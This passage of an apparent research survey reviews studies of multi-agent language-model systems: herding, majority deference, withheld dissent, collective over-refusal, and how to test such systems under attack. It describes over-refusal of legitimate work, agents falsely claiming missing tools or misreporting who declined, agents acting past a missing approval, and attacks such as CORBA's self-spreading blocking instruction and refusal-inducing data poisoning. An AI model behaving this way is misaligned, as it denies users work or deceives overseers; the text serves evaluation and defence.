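If agents treat repetition as evidence, they find a claim more credible each time another agent states it, even if that agent has no new evidence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by hiding all arguments and showing only how many agents had endorsed each option. They tested 168,480 agents based on 13 models.

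Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without knowing what others had recommended. Other agents, in 16 groups of 720, acted one after another and saw running totals of earlier recommendations. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first.

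When agents could see the totals, their recommendations moved away from those of the independent agents for all 13 models. Small early leads also tended to last. When songs were ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did for all 13 models. The eight models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models when songs were in random order, and 3.2 times as far when they were ranked by popularity.

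Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with Music Lab, an earlier experiment in which people chose songs to download. People's choices came closer to the songs' independent appeal over time. When the songs were in random order, the correlation between the two rose from 0.633 in the first half of the choices to 0.773 in the second. The language models showed no such consistent improvement. The comparison is loose because the human experiment used different songs and let people sample as many as they liked.

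Repetition may also work by steering attention. An agent could read only four of the 48 songs, so even a good song might never be read if it was unpopular. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read twelve, the effect shrank but did not disappear. No song is the correct one, so the study shows herding rather than the spread of a falsehood.

Counting heads misleads most when the heads are no longer independent. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had groups of three copies of a small open model either debate or reconsider separately for the same number of rounds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

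$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. On questions that the agents had initially disputed, twelve rounds of debate reduced this to between 1.02 and 1.07, depending on the model. Agents that reconsidered separately were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. A newcomer that counted the debating agents would see three votes for what was, in effect, one opinion.

### Deference to a majority

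Hao and colleagues tested how far agents follow the majority by using the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers answered correctly. They ran 250 cases per condition.

| Peers with the correct answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

The first correct peer showed the agent the right answer but left a majority of three wrong peers, and accuracy rose by only 8.4 points. The second correct peer broke that majority, and accuracy rose by 47.2 points. If agents had judged the options mainly on merit, the first correct peer should have raised accuracy more.

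Correctness had some effect on which answers agents adopted. In the main experiment, Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal support for their initial answers. After seeing stances, initially wrong agents that had at least one correct peer adopted the correct answer 33.1% of the time, and initially right agents adopted a wrong one about 24.4% of the time. But of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer under self-reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer to learn from, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority.

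A majority can also override a group's official safeguards. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies 15 kinds of group failure, two of which concern how groups form beliefs. In one, the majority view prevailed in repeated open discussions even when the moderator started out explicitly opposed to it. The majority also supplies most of the arguments in such a discussion, so this result doesn't show whether its size or its arguments decided the outcome. In the other, a cue identified one agent as an authority, and later agents consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards in favour of that agent's position.

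A source's influence seems to depend on more than its title. Batra and colleagues described the same peer as either a professor or a member of the public, and as having either a good or a poor record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the title did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that power over the reviewer raised errors but a senior title alone did not.

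### Persuasion by argument

An agent that rejects a bare answer can still be persuaded by an argument for it. Hao and colleagues tested this with a single peer that always gave the same wrong answer to a given question, and varied only the text that came with it. The peer gave the answer alone or added an assertion that it was correct, generic text that solved nothing, or a plausible but wrong argument about the question. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases per condition.

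| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The plausible argument worked best on every model. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer but DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, so text that merely looks like reasoning does not persuade every model. The percentages are much higher than a tester should expect in ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of yielding. This selection also makes the figures an unfair basis for ranking the three models. The arguments were longer than the other messages, and their length may explain some of their effect.

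Batra and colleagues instead removed either the peer's answer or its reasoning from real messages and measured how the receiving agent's preference changed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer relative to the agent's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7.

An agent's explanation for changing its answer may not show what persuaded it. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer immediately. Among agents that went on to change their answers, 48.5% to 65.4% already gave the new answer when interrupted, depending on the model, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% among agents that reconsidered without peers. In many debates, then, the agent had settled on the new answer before it wrote any reasons for it. A tester who reads only the transcript could mistake deference for a considered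 change of mind.

### Dissent that nobody hears

A group cannot use an objection that no agent states. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each agent for two answers per round, a public one for the group and a private one that the agent was told nobody would see. An agent counted as withholding dissent if it publicly gave the majority's answer although its previous private answer was different. Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that the private answer reveals what a model really believes.

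Their model of the discussion has three rates. The withholding rate $c$ is the share of opportunities to dissent in which the agent states the majority's answer instead. The internalization rate $a$ is the share of those cases in which its private answer moves to the majority too. The net correction rate $\gamma$ is the rate at which agents facing dissent move from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they move from right to wrong. When almost everyone is wrong, the small correct minority changes each round by a factor of

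$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The minority grows if this factor is above 1, which requires

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the critical rate $c^*$ is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27% per round if agents withhold 30% of their dissent, and shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold 70%. The critical rate is lower when agents internalize the majority's answer more readily, so the group needs more open dissent to recover.

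Mansuri and colleagues estimated the rates for nine language models on tasks in which each agent holds only some of the clues. Discussion helped less as the rate of withholding dissent rose above a team's own critical rate. To test whether withholding caused this, they fixed its rate in four models. Discussion lost nearly all its benefit when they made agents withhold all dissent. Making agents state all their dissent increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed before the change. The other three models had withheld little dissent.

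Stating dissent does not help if it moves agents toward wrong answers. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, agents that met dissent switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The critical rate there was zero, and the study found no clear relation between withholding and the benefit of discussion.

Reasoning models gained less from discussion. Switching their reasoning off lowered internalization and raised the gain. With reasoning on, they tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence. This seems to conflict with the song experiment, where reasoning models followed the crowd less. The results may differ because an agent choosing songs can read the lyrics and judge for itself, while an agent with only some of the clues may be unable to see why the majority is wrong. More reasoning about incomplete evidence could then strengthen the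 wrong answer.

### Earlier work reused as settled fact

Over a long job, an early error can turn into a list of sources, an assumption, a code outline or a criterion for judging the results. Xie and colleagues argue that this makes early errors hard to correct, and they call the resistance "consensus inertia". Later steps build on the error, so a late correction contradicts both the original claim and everything derived from it.

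Their measurement supports only part of this argument. They intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and found that 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of erroneous context had built up by then. This count rises for as long as the error stays in place, so it shows that a late correction has more to undo, but not that agents are less willing to accept it. Testing willingness would require giving the same correction at each step and recording how many agents accepted it, with and without the earlier files in place.

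Batra and colleagues isolated a related effect, the weight that an agent gives to its own earlier output. They swapped labels so that a peer's response appeared to be the agent's own previous opinion. Changing the label without changing the wording multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by between 2.1 and 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. An agent that has stated a false claim may therefore keep it partly because the claim is labelled as its own. The experiment did not test the effect of shared files, which misled the agents searching for an invented contact list in the AI Village.

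### Wrong collapse and useful correction

All these mechanisms can also spread a correct answer. In 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, Li, Liu and Yuen recorded 253 collapses from a correct majority to a wrong one. Keeping each group's initial majority answer would have avoided 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. Skipping discussion would therefore be better only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction. That might be true of a system that acts on its answers automatically, but probably not of one that drafts text for a person to check.

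This balance varied widely between models. Among groups that started with a correct majority, the collapse rate was zero for the one DeepSeek model in the study and ranged from 5.11% to 47.56% across six Qwen models. How often agents changed their answers did not reliably predict the collapse rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised at similar rates (70.5% and 72.6%), but their collapse rates were 2.15% and 8.46%.

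It is also unsettled whether debating with peers improves answers more than reconsidering them alone. Hao and colleagues found no difference in group accuracy between debate and self-reflection for GPT-4o. Li, Liu and Yuen followed up with eleven configurations of reasoning models and found that agents that debated ended with more correct answers than agents that revised privately. All eleven configurations produced both collapses and corrections.

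Accuracy can hold steady while errors become harder to notice. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an uncertain 0.5 points for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after separate reflection, so a person who relies on disagreement between agents as a warning would have received fewer warnings.

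### Conditions for spread and correction

Correction is most likely when several agents have independent access to the right answer and can show why it is right. One correct agent among several wrong ones usually isn't enough. If no agent has the answer, discussion can do little more than replace one error with another. The type of task also matters. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, one compromised agent did far less damage on multi-step mathematics than on factual statements, perhaps because agents can check a calculation themselves.

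A false claim spreads more easily if it is presented as an instruction or an official policy, enters through a highly connected agent, comes from the last speaker or is backed by a plausible argument. An adversary can arrange several of these conditions at once, while an accidental error meets them only by chance. Error rates from groups without an adversary may therefore be a poor guide to how the same groups perform under attack. Agents tend to defer to the majority, so a large honest majority offers some protection, but only while its members have not yet read the claim. Once they begin to adopt it, the same deference helps it spread.

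The published results cannot be combined into one estimate of how often interaction does harm, because the studies score different things. Xie and colleagues count agents that adopt one planted claim, or final products that contain it. Becker and colleagues count correct answers. Jamshidi scores all the hallucinated content in a text. Hashemi and colleagues measure how far a group's choices depart from those its members make independently, in tasks where no choice is true or false.

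The studies also use different baselines. Becker and colleagues compare debate with a vote among agents that read the same material, while Hao and colleagues compare it with agents that also had a second chance to answer. Xie and colleagues report adoption only in connected groups. A gain over the vote might disappear when the comparison agents also get a second chance, as it did for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

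Most of these experiments used identical copies of one model, and many of the models were small or are now old. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general capability index followed the crowd less, so the effects may be weaker in current systems. But they also found that less herding did not guarantee self-correction. Nearly all the debate results come from short exchanges on questions with a fixed set of answers. These results don't show how often agents correct one another over a long project, where an early error can shape the files that all the agents later rely on.

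## Defining and measuring collective refusal

Agents that read one another's messages can also stop each other from working. Collective refusal is harder to count than collective hallucination because the tester sees only a missing result, which can have many causes, some of them legitimate.

### Three conditions for counting a run

A run counts as a collective refusal if it meets three conditions:

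1. The task is legitimate and feasible for this system, which the tester establishes before the run.
2. The system delivers no usable result within the time limit.
3. The record traces the missing result to an agent that declined, and this decline either left the other agents unable to finish or led them to decline as well.

The collective refusal rate is the number of runs that end in collective refusal divided by the number of runs on legitimate, feasible tasks. A run fails the third condition if an isolation comparison shows that every agent would have declined on its own.

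Testers need to check that each task is feasible, because a system may deliver nothing when a task is too hard. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 50 legitimate desktop tasks. A single agent completed one and the multi-agent systems completed none, mostly because the tasks were so difficult, so these tasks could not have revealed over-refusal. A successful run by the same system proves that a task is feasible, but a tester who accepts only this proof will discard every task that the agents always refuse. For those tasks, a person can try the task with the agents' tools and permissions.

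A test that checks only whether an agent filed a report would count a task as done even when the result is unusable. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a shopping agent that had to buy eight tents. The merchant's agent insisted that only two were available, although it had 40. The shopping agent noticed that this conflicted with a public warehouse record, but still filed a report of no purchase.

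Agents' own accounts of who declined can also be wrong. In another of the recorded runs, a coordinating agent reported that four other agents had not issued the records it needed, but it had contacted only three of them. The tester therefore has to check the messages themselves. To confirm the cause, the tester can replay the run and substitute the work the declining agent should have produced. If the system then delivers, the decline caused the failure.

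### Telling a refusal from other stoppages

*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data and model outputs, distinguishes whether a model refused from whether it should have. Before the run, a tester can decide whether the model should refuse, because that depends only on the instructions and the request, but the tester needs the output to determine whether it did.

The tester can then go through the questions below for each agent that did not deliver its part, and stop at the first "yes".

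| Question | Label |
|---|---|
| Did the agent decline something that it was not permitted to do, or not permitted to do yet? | Justified refusal |
| Did it decline because the available evidence does not support an answer? | Abstention |
| Did a tool fail and leave no other permitted route to the result? | Tool failure |
| Did the agent decline work that it was able and permitted to do? | Over-refusal |
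| Did it keep producing output without doing any task work? | Blocked agent |
| Did the time limit expire while it was still working or waiting? | Timeout |

Timeout comes last because it is often a symptom of another failure. Suppose an agent refuses to read a contract because it considers this legal advice. Another agent, which needs the contract's dates for a draft, waits for them until the time limit expires. The drafting agent gets the label "timeout", but the run is a collective refusal because the over-refusal caused the missing result.

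The question about tools comes before the one about declining because an agent that reports a real outage has not refused. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that agents differ widely in how they react when a search tool refuses, so the tester should log the tool's response separately from the agent's.

Agents can also become blocked without an adversary. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw teams get stuck in rounds of questions that never led to a submission. They note that current software for communication between agents cannot distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. A tester therefore needs a rule for what counts as task work, such as producing a new file, a relevant tool result or a partial answer within a set number of turns.

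An agent's stated reason for refusing helps with labelling the refusal but is not sufficient on its own. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the model cites harm, missing tools, both or neither. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen3-8B cited harm alone in 84.1% of cases, missing tools alone in 1.6%, both in 11.7% and no reason in 1.2%. A coding scheme with only one category for harm and one for missing tools would have to assign the 11.7% that cited both to one or the other. On a legitimate task, a claim of missing tools should also be verified, because it may be false.

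Judges can find these distinctions difficult. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), two model-based coders sorted refusals by whether the model objected to the request itself or said something like "I would be guessing". They agreed on 54 of 57 items, but their kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.48. Nearly all the refusals fell into the "guessing" group, so two coders who each chose that label for almost every item would agree on most items by chance. In the same preprint, Claude Opus 5 was poor at writing questions that it would itself refuse, so asking a model what it would decline is a weak way to collect test items.

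### Refusal during planning and during execution

How much harm a refusal does depends partly on the stage at which the system refuses. Hagag and colleagues divide runs into four classes. In a planning refusal, the system declines before it acts or makes a plan. In an execution refusal, an agent declines after another agent has delegated work to it. In the other two classes, the system either takes some harmful action without reaching the objective or completes the harmful task. They describe the work as an ICML 2026 paper.

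All the tasks in these four classes were harmful, so refusal was the right result. The table shows how often GPT-4o refused as a single agent and in groups of specialists with different topologies.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks: planning | Browser tasks: execution | Coding tasks: planning | Coding tasks: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 2.5% |
| Star | 45.0% | 2.0% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
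| Chain | 53.0% | 6.0% | 8.1% | 26.2% |
| Mesh (no central coordinator) | 78.0% | 4.0% | 33.1% | 26.9% |

On the coding tasks, the single agent refused 86.9% of the time, almost always during planning, while the chain refused only 34.3% of the time, mostly after delegation. Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents in the chain receive processed outputs that hide the harmful purpose. The effect also depended on the model; GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement.

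A tester can use the same stages for legitimate tasks, where a refusal at either stage is a fault. An over-refusal during planning deprives the user of the result. During execution, it can also leave work half done, for example if an agent refuses after another has updated some of the customer records. The tester should therefore record how much work the agents had done before the refusal.

It is hard to predict whether splitting a legitimate task among agents will increase or reduce over-refusal. A fragment may look more innocent than the whole task, which could reduce over-refusal. It may also look more suspicious, as when an agent is told to delete 500 files and doesn't know they are temporary.

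Hagag and colleagues also ran legitimate tasks, but they report how many succeeded, not how many the agents refused. In the browser, the mesh completed 81.0% of them and the single agent 92.9%. Most of the mesh's failures may have come from poor coordination, although excessive caution could also have contributed, because the mesh refused more harmful browser tasks than the other two specialist topologies. When the mesh agents shared a full record of their work, success on legitimate tasks rose to 97.6%, while refusals of harmful tasks barely changed (82% to 80%). That rise amounts to only seven of the 42 legitimate browser tasks.

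Labelling errors also matter more when refusals are rare. After correcting an earlier round of mistakes, Hagag and colleagues checked a tenth of their remaining logs and found and corrected discrepancies in 7% of them. Errors at that rate would not hide a fall in refusals from 87% to 34%. But if agents over-refuse 2% of legitimate tasks, and the judge wrongly marks even 1% of the other runs as refusals, about a third of the recorded refusals are false.

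### When one necessary agent declines

A workflow can refuse far more often than any of its agents. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten agents work in a chain. The task needs all of them, and each over-refuses 2% of the time, independently of the others. The share of tasks that stop is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10} \approx 0.183,$$

or 18.3%. None of the agents has become more cautious, and none has influenced another's decision. The system refuses nine times as often as a single agent because any one of ten declines is enough to stop it.

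The next table applies the same 2% rate to other illustrative arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|
| One agent | 2.0% |
| Chain of three | 5.9% |
| Chain of ten | 18.3% |
| Chain of ten, each with a backup that declines independently | 0.4% |
| Five reviewers, of whom four must approve | 0.4% |

The backups help only if they decline different tasks from the agents they replace. If an agent and its backup run on the same model and react to the same wording, they may decline together, in which case the chain still stops 18.3% of tasks. An adversary can create this shared weakness in advance by poisoning the model's training data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) showed that such poisoning can make a model refuse legitimate requests on chosen topics while answering other requests normally.

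How often the chain stops also depends on how much the ten agents' refusals overlap. If they all decline exactly the same tasks, the chain stops 2% of the time. If no two ever decline the same task, it stops 20% of the time, which is the sum of their individual rates. Individual refusals alone cannot push the figure above 20%.

This gives the tester a way to measure the structural effect. Since a disconnected chain cannot finish any task, the tester gives each agent its own step with correct inputs and measures how often it declines. If agent $i$ declines at rate $q_i$ and the refusals are independent, the chain should stop at a rate of

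$$1-\prod_i(1-q_i).$$

If the connected chain stops at a rate well above the sum of the $q_i$, the messages between agents are causing refusals. Agents may be reacting to an earlier refusal, or a handoff may have left out the context that made the request look legitimate.

The prediction is sensitive to small errors in the individual rates. If an agent declines 10 of 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. A chain of ten such agents would stop between 10% and 31% of tasks.

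### When one refusal leads to another

In contagious refusal, an agent that has everything it needs to do a task refuses because another agent did. An agent later in a chain doesn't count if it receives a refusal instead of its input and reports that it cannot continue. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether one agent's refusal of a legitimate task makes other agents refuse it. The nearest evidence comes from models that judge whether content is safe, and from single agents with refusals in their own history.

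Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to label items as safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading messages that the researchers had written for six simulated peers. A panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe. The table shows how often harmless items were flagged.

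| What the models saw | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers that abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers that call the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

All six models labelled a question about gutting a fish as safe when they judged it alone, but as unsafe after seeing the peer messages. In a follow-up with four of the models, one wrong peer raised the share of such switches by about 12 percentage points, and six wrong peers raised it to 96%.

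Models that disagreed with their peers also switched to "unsafe" far more often (75.3% of the time) than to "safe" (16.8%). If a workflow sent every task through such a panel before acting, a few unfounded warnings could stop legitimate work. But Hu and Qu measured the labels models gave, not whether they declined tasks, and results varied widely among the proprietary models they tested.

False alarms rose even when the other agents only abstained. These abstentions might have made a model more likely to raise an alarm, but the models were also answering for a second time, which alone could have changed some answers. An experiment on contagious refusal would need to separate the effect of peers' abstentions from the effect of answering again.

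*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusal in an agent's history and then gave it ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent wrongly refused these tasks.

| Model | No earlier refusals | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
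| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

One earlier refusal had little effect on any of these models, but several in a row made both Llama models clearly more reluctant. It is not known whether agents react to each other's refusals in the same way. If they do, a single refusal would rarely spread, but a shared log that collected refusals over a long job might gradually make the whole group more cautious. Batra and colleagues found that agents give more weight to text labelled as their own, so refusals from other agents may have less influence than these figures suggest.

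A direct test would give an agent a legitimate task and all the inputs it needs, and vary only a message from a neighbour. In some runs the neighbour declines its own part, and in others it sends a neutral message of similar length. The difference in the agent's refusal rate between the two sets of runs is the contagion effect for that link. An agent may be persuaded by a reason such as "this violates the privacy policy" but not by a bare refusal, so the tester should vary the reason separately.

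### Agents that block one another

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested blocking directly in *CORBA*. They planted an instruction in one agent that kept it repeating a pointless action and made it pass the same instruction to its neighbours. The attacker only needs to get this text to one entry agent. A blocked agent stops doing everything else because it is following the planted instruction, not because it has declined a task.

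The peer-reviewed version by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Findings of ACL, calls the result "denial of collaboration". It defines an agent $a_i$ as blocked by a planted prompt $P$ from time $t_m$ if

$$a_i^t(P) = R \quad \text{for all } t \geq t_m,$$

where the response $R$ contains or triggers the same prompt again. The whole system is in a state of denial of collaboration if every agent that messages can reach from the entry agent becomes blocked after some finite delay and stays blocked. No test can confirm "stays blocked" literally, because every run ends. A tester has to replace it with a number of turns.

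Zhou and colleagues measure the share of agents that are blocked and the number of turns until that share peaks. Neither measure shows whether the system completed a legitimate task, so a system could in principle have half its agents blocked and still complete it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All are old now, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

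The share of blocked agents includes the entry agent, which the attacker reached directly. If the instruction works on this agent and spreads no further, the share is already 33% in a group of three, 20% in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten. To measure spread, the tester should leave the entry agent out. If $B$ is the published share among $n$ agents and the entry agent is always blocked, the share among the others is

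$$\frac{nB-1}{n-1}.$$

The table applies this to the averages over all four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The baseline is a simpler planted instruction that makes an agent repeat its last action and asks others to do the same.

| Agents | Minimum from the entry agent | CORBA, all agents | CORBA, other agents | Baseline, all agents | Baseline, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
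| 3 | 33.3% | 83.8% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 81.0% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 67.9% | 64.3% | 47.4% | 41.5% |

If the entry agent is not counted, CORBA did no worse against five agents than against three, although the published shares seem to show a slight decline. Its lead over the baseline was small in the smallest groups and large in groups of ten. In these tests, the frameworks let agents share their chat histories, which may have helped the baseline spread as well.

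The correction matters most when an attack barely works. The 2025 version also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and reports that 22% of agents were blocked in AutoGen groups of five. That is an average of 1.1 agents per group, including the entry agent, so the attack spread on average to one other agent for every ten runs. The simpler baseline blocked 74% in the same setting. The peer-reviewed tables replace GPT-3.5-turbo with Qwen2.5-7B.

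The number of turns to the peak is less informative in these groups. It is 1.60 for three agents, 1.80 for five and 1.90 for ten, regardless of model or framework. This suggests that the measure reflects the order in which agents speak. For example, if the peak came in the first turn when the entry agent spoke first and in the second turn otherwise, random entry points would give averages of about 1.67, 1.80 and 1.90.

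In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues restricted who could send messages to whom. The values below are averages over the four models.

| Topology | Blocked by CORBA | Turns to peak | Blocked by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 95% | 3.9 | 78% |
| Ring | 89% | 4.9 | 54% |
| Chain | 83% | 6.0 | 45% |
| Tree | 78% | 5.9 | 46% |
| Random | 72% | 6.2 | 46% |

The star peaked fastest and had the most blocked agents. The baseline always peaked in the first turn, which Zhou and colleagues take to mean that it reached only the entry agent's direct neighbours. The published percentages fit groups of six agents. In groups of that size, reaching only direct neighbours would give 44% for the chain and 50% for the ring, close to the baseline's results. It would also give 44% for a plain star, far below the reported 78%. The star may therefore have had extra links between its outer agents,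 as NetSafe's star seems to have had, which would make it a poor guide to how plain stars behave.

In a separate test with six agents in open conversation, the attack blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. The peer-reviewed version reports an average success rate of 85% for the two frameworks in its introduction, but the values in its tables average 78% across group sizes and 83% across topologies.

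### Capabilities that agents fail to notice

An agent can also decline because it wrongly believes it can't do the work. Some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents wrongly reported having no web access. One of them had to help find the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, which was too recent to be in the models' training data, and gave up after its built-in fetch tool refused two requests. In another run, an agent with the same access but running on different software found the score with a command-line request.

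Under the decision procedure above, the agent that gave up over-refused, because it had another permitted route. It also made a false claim about its own abilities. When the other agents repeat that claim and stop trying, the event is both a collective hallucination about what the group can do and a collective refusal to do it.

A tester cannot identify the mistake from the messages alone. In another run, two agents that really had no access compared their failed attempts and correctly concluded that they could not answer. Their exchange reads much like that of a team that gave up too early. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs a list of every route each agent could have used and a log of the routes it tried. The share of available routes that agents tried before declining is a simple measure of how early they gave up.

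### Stops that should have held

Reducing refusals can cause the opposite failure, in which a system continues even though an agent had good reason to stop it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how such stops get lost between agents. In a typical task, a reviewing agent finds that the security approval required to send a summary to an outside vendor is missing. A handoff carries this finding to another agent, which decides what to do. In one example, the handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

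Sun and colleagues kept only the 1,296 cases in which the reviewer had correctly identified the problem, and varied the handoff. They counted a stop condition as deactivated if the handoff weakened or lost it.

| How the handoff treated the stop condition | Deactivated | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
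| Left the unresolved approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The handoff that weakened the most stop conditions did not lead to the most forbidden actions. Checking only the final action would therefore have underestimated how often compression damaged the record that later agents might rely on. When Sun and colleagues restored the stop, the missing requirement, the person responsible and a safe alternative to a set of damaged handoffs, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%.

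These rates come from a preprint with synthetic tasks, and some design choices probably raised them. The acting agents had instructions to trust the handoff and to treat mere caveats as non-binding. In the condition with several compression steps, a single model response simulated all of them. The results show that handoffs can remove a justified stop, but not how often this happens in real workflows.

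They also affect how a tester should score refusals. When an approval is missing, the agent should hold the message and request the approval. A test that counts every unsent message as a failure to deliver would score this as an over-refusal, and a developer who tuned agents to improve that score would train them to ignore valid stops. Each such task therefore needs a matching version in which the approval has arrived, so that an agent scores well only if it waits when the approval is missing and sends the message when it has arrived.

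## Designing and scoring a test under attack

A test under attack should show whether the attack breaks a property the system must protect, and whether it does so through the connections between agents. The tester chooses the property, the adversary, the tasks and the system's settings before the first run. Each task runs under four conditions, with the agents connected or isolated and the attack present or absent.

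### The protected property

Suppose six agents read supplier contracts and vote on each contract's end date. The protected property might be that one compromised agent cannot raise either the share of false dates or the share of contracts for which the system returns no date by more than five percentage points.

Each failure needs its own limit. If the tester limits only the loss of accuracy, turning every false date into a missing one doesn't change the result. The limits can differ, because a system that triggers payments may tolerate missing dates better than false ones.

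### The adversary's position, knowledge and budget

According to Yang and colleagues, a threat model must specify where the adversary starts, what it can control, how long its influence lasts, and who and what the system protects. They distinguish four starting positions. The right-hand column below adds what happens to each attack when the tester disconnects the agents.

| Position | What the adversary controls | The same attack on isolated agents |
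|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Documents, web pages or services outside the system | Agents that retrieve the planted document still read it, but pass nothing on |
| User | Requests sent through an ordinary account | Each agent receives the manipulated request |
| Member agent | One or more of the agents | The compromised agent still votes, but no other agent reads its messages |
| Shared infrastructure | Message routing, shared storage, the aggregator or a monitoring component | Attacks on routing or storage have nothing to act on, while attacks on the aggregator still work |

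If the adversary controls only message routing, the attack does not change the isolated runs, so the tester compares only the connected runs with and without the attack.

Adversaries in the same position can differ in what they know. The benchmark *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), examined below, lets the attacker know each agent's role and tools but not its model's parameters. The peer-reviewed *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows one agent and nothing about the others. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026), an attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule substitutes a randomly chosen one. A tester should therefore state separately what the adversary knows about the models, instructions, topology, aggregator and any defence.

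The number of agents an adversary controls means little without the size of the group. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025) had one to five honest agents answer multiple-choice questions over three rounds alongside one or two adversaries. With GPT-4.1-mini and one adversary, accuracy fell by 52 points between the first and third rounds when there was one honest agent, and by 8 points when there were five. But the adversary's share of the group also fell, from a half to a sixth.

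A test can separate the effect of group size from the effect of the adversaries' share by comparing groups of different sizes in which a third of the agents are adversaries. Accuracy fell by 32 points with two honest agents and one adversary, and by 22 points with four honest agents and two adversaries. The larger group also lost less accuracy with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B, but it lost more with QwQ-32B.

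As Yang and colleagues note, classical results on fault-tolerant agreement hold only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so three out of seven is too many. They also assume that the other members follow the protocol. Honest language-model agents may instead adopt the attacker's claim and repeat it, so these results offer no guarantee even when fewer than a third of the agents are faulty.

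The message budget sets how many messages the adversary may send, how long they may be and in which rounds it may send them. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, the honest agents were less vulnerable when the adversary was kept out until they had reached a consensus. The tester should also log whether the adversary carried out the attack, because adversarial agents in the same study argued for their assigned wrong answer in only 95% to 98% of cases.

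### Tasks, settings and labels

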